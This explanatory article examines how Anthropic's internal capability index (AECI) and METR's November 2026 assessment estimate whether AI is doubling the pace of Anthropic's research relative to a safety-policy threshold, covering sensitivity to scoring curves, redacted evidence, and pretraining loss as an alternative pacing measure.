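Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index, which combines individual benchmarks, to help judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research. Its safety policy sets a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold, so a change in the index's slope can affect safety decisions. In November 2026, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

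### An index of mostly private tests

Anthropic introduced the index, now called AECI, in the system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on that card, describes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few models and tests appear in both collections, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. The indices may also measure different skills. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's tests include more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's index.

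To look for an acceleration, Anthropic splits its trend line at a chosen model and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, it tried three splits:

| Model at the split | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The last ratio covers only about two months of progress. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, correcting it would lower that ratio to about 3.1. The other two ratios are more stable because they cover longer periods. Anthropic accepted that the line had bent upwards but attributed the bend to advances by human researchers.

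### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to this threshold among the policy's recent changes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the July version as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

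Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, uses narrower-sounding wording, reporting no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". The choice of wording could determine whether the threshold has been met. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, the total rate would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI's share alone to double it. Under Cotra's paraphrase, a total of 2 is enough, as long as AI is a plausible cause.

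METR also used a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, METR's ratio would be higher than the policy's.

### The estimates from spring to November

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimate or judgement |
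|---|---|---|
| Spring | Mythos Preview system card | Ratio of 1.86 to 4.28 |
| August | Risk Report, public version | Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk Report, private version | 1.97 implied by one leading indicator |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 system card | Effect on research speed in line with current trends |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
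| October | Haiku system card | Ratio of about 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Ratio of about 1.9 |

These don't all measure the same thing. The September judgement in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, concerns that model's effect on research, not the slope of the index. The private August figure comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which reports that METR calculated it from numbers in the unpublished version. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

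The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding recent internal models to the fit, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic had announced Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October (*Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026), so the two estimates were only a month apart. The index can't show that progress sped up during that month.

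When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it still held that it hadn't met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to that decision. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and quotes the share-sale filing in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's more cautious *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

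### METR's assessment and its ranges

METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the baseline rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Brinsa notes that most of the team held this view, but not all.

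That judgement is based on more than the index. For AECI alone, METR's main estimate of the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well.

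Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Low earlier scores would make Anthropic's later gains look too large, while less tuning to benchmarks could make its own trend the better guide to real ability. Weak links between the internal and public data could also distort the comparison. They would affect the 1.4 more than the 1.9, because an error in joining the two collections would move other developers' models relative to Anthropic's.

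Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions affected them. The public case therefore relies heavily on AECI, although METR did not rely heavily on it in reaching its own judgement.

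### A model above every test

METR's data include four unreleased models, one from 2022 and three from the summer and autumn of 2026. The newest, Model 4, finished training in September or October. It scored 178.6 on AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also lists Model 4 as scoring above 50% on 15 tests. If its AECI score is based only on those tests, it lacks a harder test that would help pin down the model's position on the index.

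A model's overall score can still be reliable when the model scores above 50% on every test. On a four-option test, where guessing raises the midpoint to 62.5%, a model can score above 50% while its ability is still below the test's difficulty. Even at 80%, the sampling error of a logit is only a quarter larger than at 50%, and averaging over 15 tests removes much of it. Errors that all the tests share are a larger problem because averaging doesn't remove them.

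Suppose every test has a slope of 1.25 but the analyst assumes 1. A model two units above an easy test and two units below a hard one has logits of 2.5 and −2.5. The analyst therefore estimates the model's ability as half a unit too high from the easy test and half a unit too low from the hard one, so the errors cancel. If both tests are two units below the model, both estimates are half a unit too high.

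The choice of link function has a similar effect. In this invented example, a developer's best score on a fixed set of tests rises from 40% to 60% in one year and to 85% the next. The table compares the two yearly gains under five curves introduced earlier.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ramp | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Probit | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Logit | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
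| Double log | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.96 |
| Cauchit | 0.65 | 1.64 | 2.52 |

Depending on the curve, the same three scores could imply almost anything from a mild speed-up to far more than a doubling. If the scores had been 30%, 45% and 65%, all five ratios would have been between 1.2 and 1.5. The ratios differ much more from curve to curve once the last score enters the upper tail.

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 probably reflects the same problem. A test's S-curve is the sum of its tasks' curves, so changing the assumed distribution of difficulty amounts to changing the link function. Most of the alternatives fit about equally well, just as a ramp fitted Epoch's index as well as a sigmoid did. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty than 1.5 to 2.8, which assumes one particular curve.

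### Which errors raise the ratio and which lower it

Ignoring wrong answer keys would make the acceleration ratio too low. If the tests in the example have a true ceiling of 95%, the corrected logit gives a ratio of 1.87 instead of 1.64, because the rise to 85% covers more of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Assuming too low a ceiling would make the ratio too high. A logit-based ratio would also be too low for many-step tests, probably including many coding and agent tasks, if the double log suits them better.

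Underestimated slopes, a particular risk for new tests with few scores, would instead inflate the ratio. If the tests that determine recent growth were 20% steeper than assumed, a measured ratio of 1.9 would mean a true ratio of about 1.6. A slow baseline period would also inflate the ratio, as would a shift in the tests towards skills that Anthropic had recently begun to train more heavily. Lewis suspects that a similar shift caused the 2024 bend.

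The size of the acceleration limits how much of it such errors can explain. On METR's main line, AECI rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, compared with about 15 before, a ratio of about 1.9. If upper-tail errors had added 3 points to the latest models, the gain over the year would be 26 points and the ratio would fall to 1.7. Removing the acceleration entirely would take an error of about 14 points. Some of METR's alternative curves come close to removing it, but several errors in the same direction seem more likely to reduce the ratio to 1.5 than to 1.

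The plausible range extends well above and below the threshold of 2, so the index can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. That uncertainty matters more here than the difference between 1.5 and 1.9. Even with a perfect scale, a two-piece fit can produce false alarms, as it often did in the simulations by Ho and colleagues.

### A jump or a faster climb

Mythos models belong to a larger class than Opus models, so part of the bend could be a one-off gain from size. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the older trend line, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about 1 point above it. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The internal models weaken that argument because they continue the steeper climb.

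A jump followed by faster growth remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a later slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Allowing a ten-week delay before Mythos affected research raised this to 1.69. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Of the 29 points gained in a year, 15 would have come at the old rate, so if 5 more came from a jump, the remaining growth was about 1.6 times as fast as before. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but the chart has too few models to confirm a gradual rise.

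*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a more fundamental objection. It compares developers on Epoch's public index, in a post written after METR's assessment appeared. In that comparison, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic didn't accelerate until late 2025. Each company sped up only once, by about twofold. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did, with coding agents contributing little.

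This would help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when all developers were included, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already be part of the baseline. It also weakens the inference that AI research assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration, which the threshold's second condition requires, though it doesn't undermine the finding that the acceleration happened.

The same comparison is evidence against a stretched scale, which would have bent both companies' lines at the same scores. Anthropic passed 130 points on Epoch's index, close to where the industry trend had bent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but its progress did not speed up. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in 2025 and would have been first to pass the score where Anthropic's line later bent, yet nostalgebraist sees no second bend in OpenAI's line. However, the data for single developers are sparse, and AECI uses different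 tests.

### Evidence from outside the index

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Little published evidence supports that figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

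In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and progress doesn't speed up by the same factor as staff do. Cotra offers a rough conversion. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If each had contributed half of past growth and compute growth stayed the same, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If it is proportional to the square root of each, labour alone would have to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

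Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because further discoveries get harder to find. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the agreement is weak evidence because the calculation is very rough and the polls only counted emoji reactions. A similar calculation in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an overall speed-up of 1.75 from a fourfold gain in labour. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely at the time and gives a guess of about 1.55.

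Kwa (2026) instead started from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line is as useful as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The assumption is doubtful, since AI can write longer code for the same purpose, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, a doubling of researchers' output would fall well short of the increase needed to double the pace of progress in Cotra's model.

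### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Each developer would commit to stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and compares trends in loss with trends in the Epoch-style index. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on it.

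Loss avoids several problems with AECI. On a fixed body of text, it doesn't have a ceiling of 100%, so developers don't have to keep replacing the test. A limit set at a particular loss also needs no breakpoint or baseline period. But equal falls in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. And, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could make its models much more capable without any change in loss.

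That blind spot could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, AECI should start rising faster in late 2025 while pretraining loss keeps falling at its earlier pace. If loss also began to fall faster, reinforcement learning couldn't be the only cause. Neither result would show how much of the work AI had done, because AI assistants can speed up research on both stages of training.
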